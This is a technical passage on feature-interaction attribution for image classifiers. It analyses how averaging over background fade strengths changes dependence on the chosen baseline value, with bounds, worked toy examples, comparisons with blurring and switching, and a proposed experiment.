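Plotting I_α(S) against α, with the mean as a horizontal line, would reveal both the thresholds and the cancellations. Statisticians already use this kind of plot for single features. *midr* (2025), which introduces a software package for interpreting models, describes the ceteris paribus curve, which shows how a prediction changes when one feature varies and the others stay fixed. It also describes a centred version, which subtracts the value at a reference point so that all curves start from zero. Subtracting I_0(S) would centre the curve of I_α(S) in the same way. Its height would then show only what the background adds to the effect of the parts, and would equal I(S ∪ {g}) at the right-hand end.

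*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) gives a synthetic example in which such curves for individual data points are parabolas, some opening upwards and some downwards, but their average is almost flat and hides this variation. The paper also warns that many overlapping curves can form a "spaghetti plot" that is hard to interpret. A face with nine parts would have 512 curves, one for each set of parts, so it would be sensible to plot only the sets whose effects are salient at one or more strengths. Selecting sets by their average effects would omit those whose effects cancel across strengths.

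A table can report a measure of spread beside the mean. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the variance or the interquartile range before relying on an average. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the variance of a feature's local effects across many rows of data to measure how strongly the feature interacts with the others. By the same reasoning, the standard deviation of I_α(S) over the background strengths measures how much the effect of a set of parts depends on the background. It is zero if the effect is the same at every strength.

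| Joint effect of nose and mouth | I_0 | I_1 | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 1 + 3α | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| Switch at 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.20 |
| Switch at 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.20 |
| Reversal, 4 − 8α | 4 | −4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.31 |

The mean differs between the two switches but doesn't show the reversal. The reversal is clear from the standard deviation, which is the same for both switches. No single column distinguishes all four cases in a way that explains them, so the curve is worth including for any effect that supports an important conclusion.

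The curve requires no further runs of the network if the researcher keeps the outputs at each strength. It doesn't show which piece of the background is responsible, because the wall and the shirt fade together. Marking the shirt as a tenth part would separate their effects.

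## How much dependence on the baseline value remains

The curve of I_α(S) starts with the background at its baseline value and ends with its original pixels. Choosing another baseline value leaves the end of the curve the same but changes the rest, so the average generally changes too. Li and Zhang don't examine by how much. The limits and worked figures below come from applying their definition, and no published source gives them unless the text names one.

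### A limit that averaging halves

Write J(z) for the interaction effect of the parts in S when the background pixels have the values z. Suppose that J changes by at most L for each unit of change in the background:

|J(z) − J(z′)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

Here ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between two backgrounds, the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. L is a Lipschitz constant.

Now switch the background's baseline value from b to b′. With the background masked, the effect goes from J(b) to J(b′), so it moves by at most L‖b − b′‖. At strength α, the two blended backgrounds are αx + (1 − α)b and αx + (1 − α)b′, where x is the original background. The original pixels cancel when one subtracts the two blends, which leaves (1 − α)(b − b′). The effect at that strength therefore moves by at most (1 − α) · L‖b − b′‖, and the average by at most

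∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − α) · L‖b − b′‖ dα = ½ · L‖b − b′‖

The baseline value has a weight of 1 − α in the blend. This weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the background gets stronger, and its mean is one half.

The same factor of one half appears in published results about the input, which is the other end of the path. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, bound how much their scores change when the input changes slightly and the baseline stays fixed. Changing the input by η shifts the point at strength t by tη, and t also has a mean of one half. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove a similar bound for Integrated Gradients under changes in the input.

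They also show that the bound for Integrated Gradients can fail if the network contains ReLU or max functions, whose gradients jump. A change of baseline can also make the bound fail. For the function max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1), changing the baseline from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) moves the whole score of 0.99 from the first feature to the second. Li and Zhang average outputs, which don't jump in such networks, so the bound on their average still holds.

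A finite L exists for most deep learning architectures. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that these architectures have a Lipschitz constant because their layers do. They prove that the same constant holds for the outputs on masked inputs when the masked parts are set to fixed baseline values. An interaction effect combines 2^|S| of these outputs, so its L is at most 2^|S| times the network's constant, or four times for a pair of parts.

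The limit can rarely be calculated. Myana and colleagues call these constants generally intractable for deep networks, apart from networks designed to have a constant of 1. Even for those, the limit is too loose to be useful. If the background fills half of a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, the distance between a black and a white background is about 274. The limit would then allow the averaged effect of a pair to change by almost 550, on a log-odds scale where 5 means a probability above 99%. The proof's useful result is the factor of one half, which applies to the worst case.

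### Moving the background's baseline value

In the worked model of the nose, the mouth and a background, the joint effect of nose and mouth is 1 + 3z. If the background's baseline value moves from 0 to 0.4, the background at strength α is 0.4 + 0.6α, with a mean of 0.7. The masked effect rises from 1 to 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, and the averaged effect rises from 2.5 to 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1. With the original background, the effect stays at 4.

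When the baseline value changes by 0.4, the masked effect changes by 1.2 and the average by 0.6. Since L is 3, these are the largest changes the proof allows.

The new baseline value lies on the line from the old one to the original background, so the new fade covers the old strengths from 0.4 to 1, and the new average is the mean of the old curve over that range. A researcher who has used ten midpoints can drop the four lowest strengths and average the other six without running the network again. A baseline value off that line, such as white instead of black, needs a complete new set of runs.

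The table shows how the same change in baseline value affects the straight-line response and the two switches from the worked model. It also includes the mean of the two extremes, ½[I_0(S) + I_1(S)].

| Response to the background | Masked | Averaged | Mean of the extremes | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at 0.2 | 1 → 4 | 3.4 → 4 | 2.5 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Straight line | 1 → 2.2 | 2.5 → 3.1 | 2.5 → 3.1 | 4 → 4 |
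| Switch at 0.8 | 1 → 1 | 1.6 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 4 → 4 |

With the early switch, averaging reduces dependence on the baseline value by more than the factor of one half, because the average changes by 0.6 and the masked effect by 3. With the late switch, averaging increases this dependence.

### When averaging adds dependence

At a threshold of 0.8, backgrounds of 0 and 0.4 are both too faint for the classifier to detect, so the masked effect is 1 in both cases. But raising the baseline value from 0 to 0.4 moves the average from 1.6 to 2.0, because a fade that starts at 0.4 has a third of its strengths above the threshold, compared with a fifth for one that starts at 0. The averaging therefore introduces this whole difference.

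This doesn't contradict the proof, which uses the steepest response between the baseline value and the original to limit how far the average can move. A true switch has no finite L, but a steep ramp from 0.75 to 0.85 gives the same four numbers with L = 30. The limit for the average is then 6, well above the change of 0.4. The limit for the masked effect is 12, although the masked effect doesn't move in this example.

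Even without a threshold in the response, the average can change more than the masked effect when the baseline value changes. In the toy classifier p · q · (1 + g²), whose response is a gentle curve, the same change of baseline value raises the masked effect by 0.16, from 1 to 1.16, and the average by 0.19, from 1.33 to 1.52.

If the baseline value moves a small fraction of the way towards the original, the masked effect I_0(S) changes at a rate equal to the slope of I_α(S) at α = 0, and the average Ī(S) changes at the rate Ī(S) − I_0(S). Averaging therefore adds dependence on such a move whenever the slope is smaller in magnitude than this difference. In the straight-line case, the slope is 3 and the difference is 1.5, so averaging reduces the dependence. It adds dependence in the toy classifier, where the slope is 0 and the difference is 0.33.

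The output sometimes starts flat when a whole picture fades in. Myana and colleagues followed the mean output for 100 ImageNet photographs from a black baseline to the original image, and found that it stayed flat, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. But for a photograph of a harvester in Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, most of the rise came in the first third of the fade from grey. Both studies measured the class output while the whole picture faded, so neither shows how often an interaction effect starts flat when only the background fades.

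The mean of the two extremes is safer for anyone whose sole aim is to reduce baseline dependence. I_1(S) doesn't involve the background's baseline value, so changing that value always changes this mean by exactly half as much as it changes the masked effect. The mean therefore never adds dependence, though it sometimes changes more than the average over all strengths does, as with the early switch. It needs a fifth of the runs that ten strengths take but, like Archipelago's detector, misses any effect that appears only at intermediate strengths.

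### Leaving the background alone

The last column of the table never changes because the baseline value has zero weight in the background at full strength. Keeping the original background therefore removes this kind of dependence completely. It is also the simplest option, and Chen and colleagues used it.

The drawback is that the result is specific to that background. The original pixels have a weight of α in the blend, so the proof also works with the original and baseline backgrounds exchanged. If the photograph's own background changes, the effect measured on it can change by up to L times the distance between the old and new backgrounds, and the average by up to half that, while the masked effect does not change. In the worked model, if the same face appears in front of a dimmer wall, with z = 0.5 instead of 1, the effect on the original background falls from 4 to 2.5 and the average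 from 2.5 to 1.75, while the masked effect stays at 1.

Dependence on the original background is less of a problem than dependence on the baseline value, because the wall is in the photograph and the network responds to it, whereas the researcher made up the baseline value. The original background therefore seems the better choice for explaining why a network classified a single photograph as it did, and it also lets the effects add up to the actual output. The case for masking or averaging is stronger when comparing photographs. Li and Zhang, for example, test whether the same sets of parts matter in different faces. Each face has its own wall behind it, and with the original backgrounds those walls would contribute in full to the differences.

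### The choice of strengths

The factor of one half comes from drawing α uniformly. For any other distribution of strengths, the limit is (1 − E[α]) L‖b − b′‖, where E[α] is the mean strength. The table gives the weights of the two ends for several distributions, along with the nose-and-mouth effect in the straight-line model with a baseline value of 0.

| Strengths | Weight of the baseline value | Weight of the original | Nose-and-mouth effect |
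|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.42 |
| α² instead of α | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The two weights add up to 1, so a distribution that puts less weight on the baseline value puts more on the photograph's own background. The choice of distribution affects the result about as much as the baseline value does. Replacing α with α² changes the effect by 0.5, and moving the baseline value from 0 to 0.4 changed it by 0.6. Averaging therefore partly replaces the arbitrary choice of a baseline value with an arbitrary choice of distribution.

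Research on Integrated Gradients might seem to favour weaker strengths. Miglani and colleagues found that the output usually makes most of its rise at low strengths and then saturates, meaning it hardly changes. Across 2,500 ImageNet photographs, Inception-v3's output completed 90% of its rise at an average strength of 0.28, compared with 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19. The saturated stretch still contributed heavily to the scores. In Inception-v3, its contribution was about 2.5 times that of the earlier stretch, by the usual measure of vector length.

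Keeping only the early stretch made the scores less sensitive to small changes in the input and improved their performance on a deletion test. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) similarly concentrates on the region where the output changes fastest. In one of its examples, the gradients at a strength of 0.02 are enough for an excellent explanation.

Copying this restriction for background strengths would be a mistake. Averaging over strengths from 0 to 0.28 gives the baseline value a weight of 0.86, which loses most of the protection that averaging can offer. The reason for the restriction also doesn't apply here. Integrated Gradients is degraded by noisy gradients in the saturated stretch, where the output is nearly constant. Li and Zhang average outputs, so a nearly constant stretch does no harm.

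If the interaction effects saturate early too, keeping the higher strengths makes the average less dependent on the baseline value. In the switch at 0.2, four fifths of the strengths give the effect on the original background. The average is then close to I_1(S), so a researcher could report that instead, since it takes a tenth of the runs and doesn't depend on the background's baseline value.

### The baseline values of the parts

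Averaging over background strengths does not affect the values that replace the masked parts. A masked nose takes its full baseline value at every background strength, so no weight of 1 − α reduces that value's influence.

If the baseline values of the nose and the mouth in the worked model both change from 0 to 0.5, while the background's stays at 0, the joint effect at strength α becomes (1 − 0.5)² × (1 + 3α), a quarter of what it was.

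| Averaged effect | Parts masked with 0 | Parts masked with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| I(∅) | 2 | 3.625 |
| I({nose}) | 2 | 1.625 |
| I({mouth}) | 0 | 0.625 |
| I({nose, mouth}) | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Total | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The joint effect falls to a quarter, from 2.5 to 0.625, and the mouth gains an effect of its own. The total stays the same, as completeness requires. The effects on the masked and the original background also fall to a quarter, from 1 to 0.25 and from 4 to 1. This factor is the same for every background strength and for the average over all of them.

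The same is true of the two-variable product from Ren and colleagues, where one pair of baseline values gave a joint effect of *w* and another gave 6*w*. If a background multiplied that product by some factor, averaging would multiply both effects by the mean factor, and one would still be six times the other. Another of their functions contains the term −1.98x₆(x₄ − 0.94), with both variables equal to 1. By their standard, the correct Shapley value of x₆ is −0.06, but a baseline of zero gives 0.87 and the dataset mean gives 0.19. A background that didn't interact with these variables would leave all three values unchanged at every strength.

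Suppose the masked parts also fade from their baseline values to their original pixels, and the joint effect is averaged over that fade too. For a product of two variables that fade together, this multiplies the joint effect by one third whatever the baseline values are. The results become *w*/3 and 2*w*, so the ratio is still six.

In practice, a change of masking convention usually alters the parts and the background together. Li and Zhang, for instance, give a single convention for each dataset. If the parts' baseline values move to 0.5 and the background's to 0.4 at the same time, the three versions of the nose-and-mouth effect change like this:

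| Background | Old baseline values | New baseline values | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 1 | 0.55 | −45% |
| Averaged | 2.5 | 0.775 | −69% |
| Original | 4 | 1 | −75% |

The masked effect changes the least because the higher background value raises it and the higher part values lower it, so the two changes partly cancel. An experiment that compared two conventions could therefore make averaging look harmful, even in a model where averaging halves the dependence on the background's baseline value. To see what averaging does, an experimenter would have to change the background's baseline value while keeping the parts' values fixed.

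### The foreground boundary

The outlines of the parts decide which baseline values the averaging can affect, because only pixels outside every outline fade.

If a researcher redraws the foreground in the worked model to include the background as a third part, the joint effect of nose and mouth is the one measured with that part masked. Raising the third part's baseline value from 0 to 0.4 increases this effect from 1 to 2.2 and reduces the effect of all three parts together from 3 to 1.8. The two effects still sum to 4, so the change in baseline value only shifts some of the effect from the trio to the pair. With the old boundary, the pair's averaged effect moved by 0.6, half of the 1.2 change with the new boundary.

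Li and Zhang's face task shows how much the averaged effects can depend on the outlines. The networks detect eyeglasses, but none of the nine outlined parts is a pair of glasses. The pixels of a frame belong to whichever outline they fall inside, and any that fall between outlines, perhaps at the temples, count as background. Those pixels fade with the rest of the background, even though they show the object the network has learned to detect. Drawing the outlines a few pixels wider would assign them to an eye or a cheek, which could change the averaged effects of those parts even if the photograph, the network and the baseline values stayed the same.

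## Whether half-masked images are valid tests, and what measurements show

With ten midpoints as strengths, every image used to compute an averaged effect has a partly faded background. If the baseline value is a pale grey, a wall behind a face looks washed out at strength 0.45, but the fading stops at the outline of the face. Few training photographs look like this, so the network's output may depend partly on how it handles low contrast, and the average would include that as an effect of the nose and mouth.

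*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists off-manifold perturbations, changes that take an input away from realistic data, among the common failures of attribution methods. It treats the baseline and the path from the baseline to the input as separate choices. A sensible baseline value therefore doesn't guarantee that the images along the path are realistic.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why a straight fade can cause trouble. The fade brings in broad shapes and the finest texture at the same rate, and networks are very sensitive to fine texture. In the paper's example, the predicted probability has sharp spikes as a photograph of a retriever fades in. The whole picture was faded in from black, so a fade that leaves the face intact may cause less trouble.

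### How low contrast enters the average

The formula for I(S) removes part of the problem because its terms alternate in sign. If the fog lowers all the outputs at a given strength by the same amount, the reductions cancel for every S except the empty set.

They don't cancel if the fog changes the network's response to the parts. Suppose the nose and mouth have a joint effect of 3 on the masked background and also on the original one, but the classifier loses half of this effect at half strength:

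I_α(S) = 3 · [1 − 2α(1 − α)]

The average is 2, whereas averaging only the two extremes would give 3, the effect at each. A plot of I_α(S) would show the dip in the middle but not whether low contrast caused it.

### Whether a masked background is stranger still

One could reply that a fully masked background is even less natural than a faded one. In pixel distance, a background at strength α is (1 − α) times as far from the original as the masked background is, so at α = 0.75 it is a quarter as far.

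*Back to the Baseline* gives this reply some experimental support. The study replaced increasing numbers of pixels in ImageNet photographs and measured how unfamiliar the results were to the network, using the distance to the most similar training image in the network's internal features. In the insertion test, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, 80% of the score came from images far from the training data. In the deletion test, which starts from the original photograph, 80% came from images still close to it. Heavily altered images were therefore less familiar to the network than lightly altered ones, but the study replaced pixels completely rather than fading them.

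The reply fails when the masked background looks natural. Suppose the baseline is a plain studio backdrop and the original background is a bookshelf. The original and the fully masked image both look like ordinary portraits, but every mixture of them looks like a double exposure. Distance to the original photograph is then misleading, because the fully masked image is close to other real photographs. The reply is therefore weaker for natural-looking baselines, which a careful researcher might prefer, than for crude ones such as black. For the CelebA faces, the average colour behind the head is probably a smooth neutral tone, so Li and Zhang's fully masked backgrounds may resemble their networks' training images more than the half-faded ones do.

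Natural-looking backgrounds can also restore what the masking should remove, as with the beetle's reconstructed wing case. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If the snow were masked, an image generator would replace it with more snow. Among the fixed baselines in the study, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. The networks even predicted classes confidently for images that consisted entirely of a baseline.

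The study's solution is to search for an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This image gave a better trade-off than the fixed baselines, but it differs greatly from one network to another. Using it as the background's baseline value would make it harder to compare effects between networks, and that comparison was one of Li and Zhang's main tests.

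Keeping the original background removes only the unfamiliarity that comes from the background, so it doesn't make all the images realistic either. For a face with nine parts, a patch still covers at least one part in 511 of the 512 images.

### Blurring the background

A background can also be weakened by blurring it instead of fading it. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) uses a gradually increasing blur. Its method, Blur Integrated Gradients, tracks the output from a heavily blurred picture to the sharp original and credits each pixel along the way. Xu and colleagues, like Ren and colleagues, are concerned that altering an image can also add features.

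They take a rule from scale-space theory, which studies images at different levels of smoothing. As the alteration gets stronger, bright spots must not get brighter and dark spots must not get darker. This also prevents new spots from appearing. The Gaussian blur, whose weights follow a bell curve, is the only smoothing filter that satisfies this rule and a few symmetry and continuity conditions.

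Fading to black satisfies a weaker version, since it creates no new spots but darkens the existing dark ones. Fading to random noise does not satisfy even the weaker version. In a photograph of a starfish, Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline highlighted areas outside the relevant region.

Li and Zhang's fade also satisfies the weaker version if the baseline value is one flat colour. At strength α, the background is that colour plus α times the original background's difference from it, so every spot stays where it was. The main risk is low contrast rather than invented shapes.

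Xu and colleagues blur whole pictures and don't discuss a further advantage of blurring only the background. Photographers often leave the background out of focus, so a sharp face in front of a blurred wall looks like an ordinary portrait. Blurring probably produces more familiar images than any other way of weakening a background.

Xu and colleagues' method still requires choosing a maximum blur strong enough to leave no information, although they say it removes the need for a baseline. A little extra blur doesn't change their scores, because a stretch where the output no longer changes adds nothing, whereas a plain mean like Li and Zhang's would count that stretch in full.

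The choice of blur widths could change the average a lot. For an image of a Maltese dog, most of the score built up at blur widths between 0 and 3 pixels, and for a steel arch bridge, between 3 and 6. Kim and colleagues ran the same method with a maximum width of 35. If the details of a background disappear at similar widths, 9% of evenly spaced widths would be below 3 and 17% below 6. Xu and colleagues space their steps evenly in the square of the width, which would put less than 1% below 3. An average over either series would be close to the effect with the background blurred away.

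Blurring also moves colour across outlines. If the researcher blurs the whole photograph and then masks the hair, some of the hair's colour remains as a halo in the background. To prevent this, the researcher would need to blur the background separately, ignoring the pixels of the parts.

### Switching pieces on and off

A third option is to divide the background into pieces and show each piece either fully or not at all. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) connects this with fading through a single setting, the step size *m*. Its method, Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, puts the *n* pixels of an image in a random order and divides them into groups of *m*. It then fades in one group at a time, keeping earlier groups at full strength and later ones at their baseline values. Each pixel gets its Integrated Gradients score from the fade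 of its own group, and the method averages these scores over all orders.

When *m* = *n*, all the pixels form one group and fade together, which gives Integrated Gradients. When *m* = 1, each pixel fades alone. Its score is the output after the fade minus the output before it, so the intermediate brightness values don't matter. This is the Baseline Shapley method, which switches pixels on and off.

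Schut and colleagues prove that the scores satisfy completeness and seven other conditions for every positive step size, so those conditions give no reason to prefer either fading or switching.

Even a 28 × 28 picture has about 10^1930 possible pixel orders, so Schut and colleagues sample them at random. On Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and ImageNet, large steps gave very similar results to single-pixel steps and took far less time to compute. This suggests that fading many pixels at once can be almost equivalent to switching them, as long as most pixels are at their original or baseline values at any moment. In Li and Zhang's procedure, however, the whole background is at low contrast at the same time.

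A researcher could apply switching to a background by cutting the wall into patches and showing a random selection of them in each set of masked images. No pixel would have an intermediate brightness, so a response to fog could not affect the average. But the patchwork would have hard edges, and a network might respond to those.

In the worst case, switching also protects less well than fading against a change of baseline value. If each pixel is masked half of the time, the average distance between the backgrounds for two baseline values can be up to √½, or 0.71, of the distance between the two fully masked backgrounds. The bound is therefore 0.71 for switching, compared with one half for fading. For a straight-line response, the change is one half under both procedures.

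### What recent measurements compare

Several recent papers measure baseline dependence, but most measure the quality of scores for single pixels. Kim and colleagues compared methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-18 and three baselines. Their method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, splits the difference between the baseline and the photograph into components and adds the strongest first, so broad shapes usually appear before fine texture. Guided Integrated Gradients starts with the pixels that have the smallest gradients. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

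| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blur | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Kim and colleagues conclude from the small range that their method is robust to the choice of baseline. However, the three methods rank in a different order with each baseline. Spectral Integrated Gradients leads the plain version by 0.189 with black but by only 0.010 with blur. Most of its advantage in this test therefore depends on the black baseline, which is the default for these three methods in the paper's main comparison.

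A small range means the explanations were of similar quality, but it doesn't show that they agreed. Two maps could highlight different pixels and still get the same score.

Results from Myana and colleagues show how far such measures can diverge. They tested their own method on two networks, ResNet101 and the newer EVA-02, with twelve baselines that included flat colours, noise, blur and scrambled versions of the photograph. On EVA-02, changing the baseline from black to Gaussian noise slightly improved the insertion score, from 0.591 to 0.612, but reduced the score for how well the highlighted pixels overlapped with the object from 0.132 to 0.032. On ResNet101, the same change barely affected the overlap score, which fell from 0.162 to 0.158.

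Flat colours were mostly safer, with overlaps within 8.4% of each other on both networks. But a randomly chosen colour made the explanations for ResNet101 over a hundred times more sensitive to small changes in the input than black did. Myana and colleagues argue that their comparisons with other methods still hold because they gave every method the same baseline. This is doubtful, since Kim and colleagues also used the same baselines for all three methods, and the methods ranked differently with each baseline (see the table above).

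*Back to the Baseline* varied the baseline used to judge explanations, not the one used to produce them. It scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs and eleven baselines. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline in the deletion test but was much more stable in the insertion test. The paper doesn't treat this stability as a strength, because insertion starts from very unfamiliar images and so favours any method that quickly makes the image look normal again, whichever baseline is in use. Similarly, averaged interaction effects might hardly change between baseline values only because the network reacts to partial masking in the same way each time.

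Only one of these measurements includes interactions. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) explains networks that make predictions about molecules and other graphs, treating each node as a variable. It runs the network on a small sample of masked graphs, fits a compact approximation to the outputs, and calculates Shapley values and interactions from the approximation. With as few as 50 runs, the Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact values, where 1 means the two sets are proportional.

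High accuracy here means that the approximation matches the exact values for the same baseline, not that the interactions agree across baselines. Heidari and Rabusseau describe the baseline as one of the choices that define the problem. In Ren and colleagues' two-variable product, an approximation could be perfect for both pairs of baseline values even though the two joint effects differ by a factor of six.

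None of these works tests averaging over background strengths. The closest comparison comes from an earlier study, cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that compared explanations of the same prediction from different attribution methods rather than different baselines. Across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation was below 0.5.

### An experiment on the averaging itself

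A direct test could reuse Li and Zhang's 50 annotated faces and trained networks. The researcher would first keep the parts' baseline values fixed and try five for the background: black, white, the dataset mean, a blur and the background of another photograph. For each, the researcher would compute all the effects with the background masked, with the original background, and averaged over ten background strengths. A second round would fix the background's baseline value and try five masking conventions for the parts.

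The original background is the same for all five, so it needs only one set of 512 runs in the first round. Both rounds together take 53,248 runs per photograph, or about 2.7 million per network for 50 faces. This is feasible on one graphics card for networks this small.

Ren and colleagues' measure judges each masking convention separately, so the experiment would need a measure that compares the effects for two baseline values, b and b′:

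D = Σ |I(S; b) − I(S; b′)| / ½ Σ ( |I(S; b)| + |I(S; b′)| )

Both sums run over all non-empty sets of parts. D is 0 if the two baseline values give identical effects, and it cannot exceed 2. The worked model of a nose, a mouth and a background shows what to expect if the response is linear. As before, the background's baseline value moves from 0 to 0.4 in one test, and the parts' baseline values move from 0 to 0.5 in the other.

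| Background | D when the background's baseline value changes | D when the parts' baseline values change |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Averaged | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Original | 0 | 0.80 |

If real networks behaved like this, averaging would lower D considerably in the first test but not in the second. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects would also be useful, because D can be high even when all the effects grow by the same factor.

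A low D is not enough to recommend a procedure, since one that gave every photograph the same effects would score a perfect 0. The researcher should also repeat Li and Zhang's test of whether two networks share the same salient sets. A procedure that lowered both D and this overlap would have removed some of the signal along with the baseline dependence.

The researcher could test the fog objection by repeating the averaging with blurred backgrounds and again with switched ones, and measuring how unfamiliar the images are at each strength. If the effects dip where the faded images are least familiar, and neither blurring nor switching produces a similar dip, low contrast would be the likely cause. If all three procedures gave similar averages, the objection would be much weaker.

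The comparison should also include the mean of I_0(S) and I_1(S), because it needs no further runs and never shows the network a half-faded image. If it had an equally low D and equally high overlap between networks, the intermediate strengths would not be worth running.
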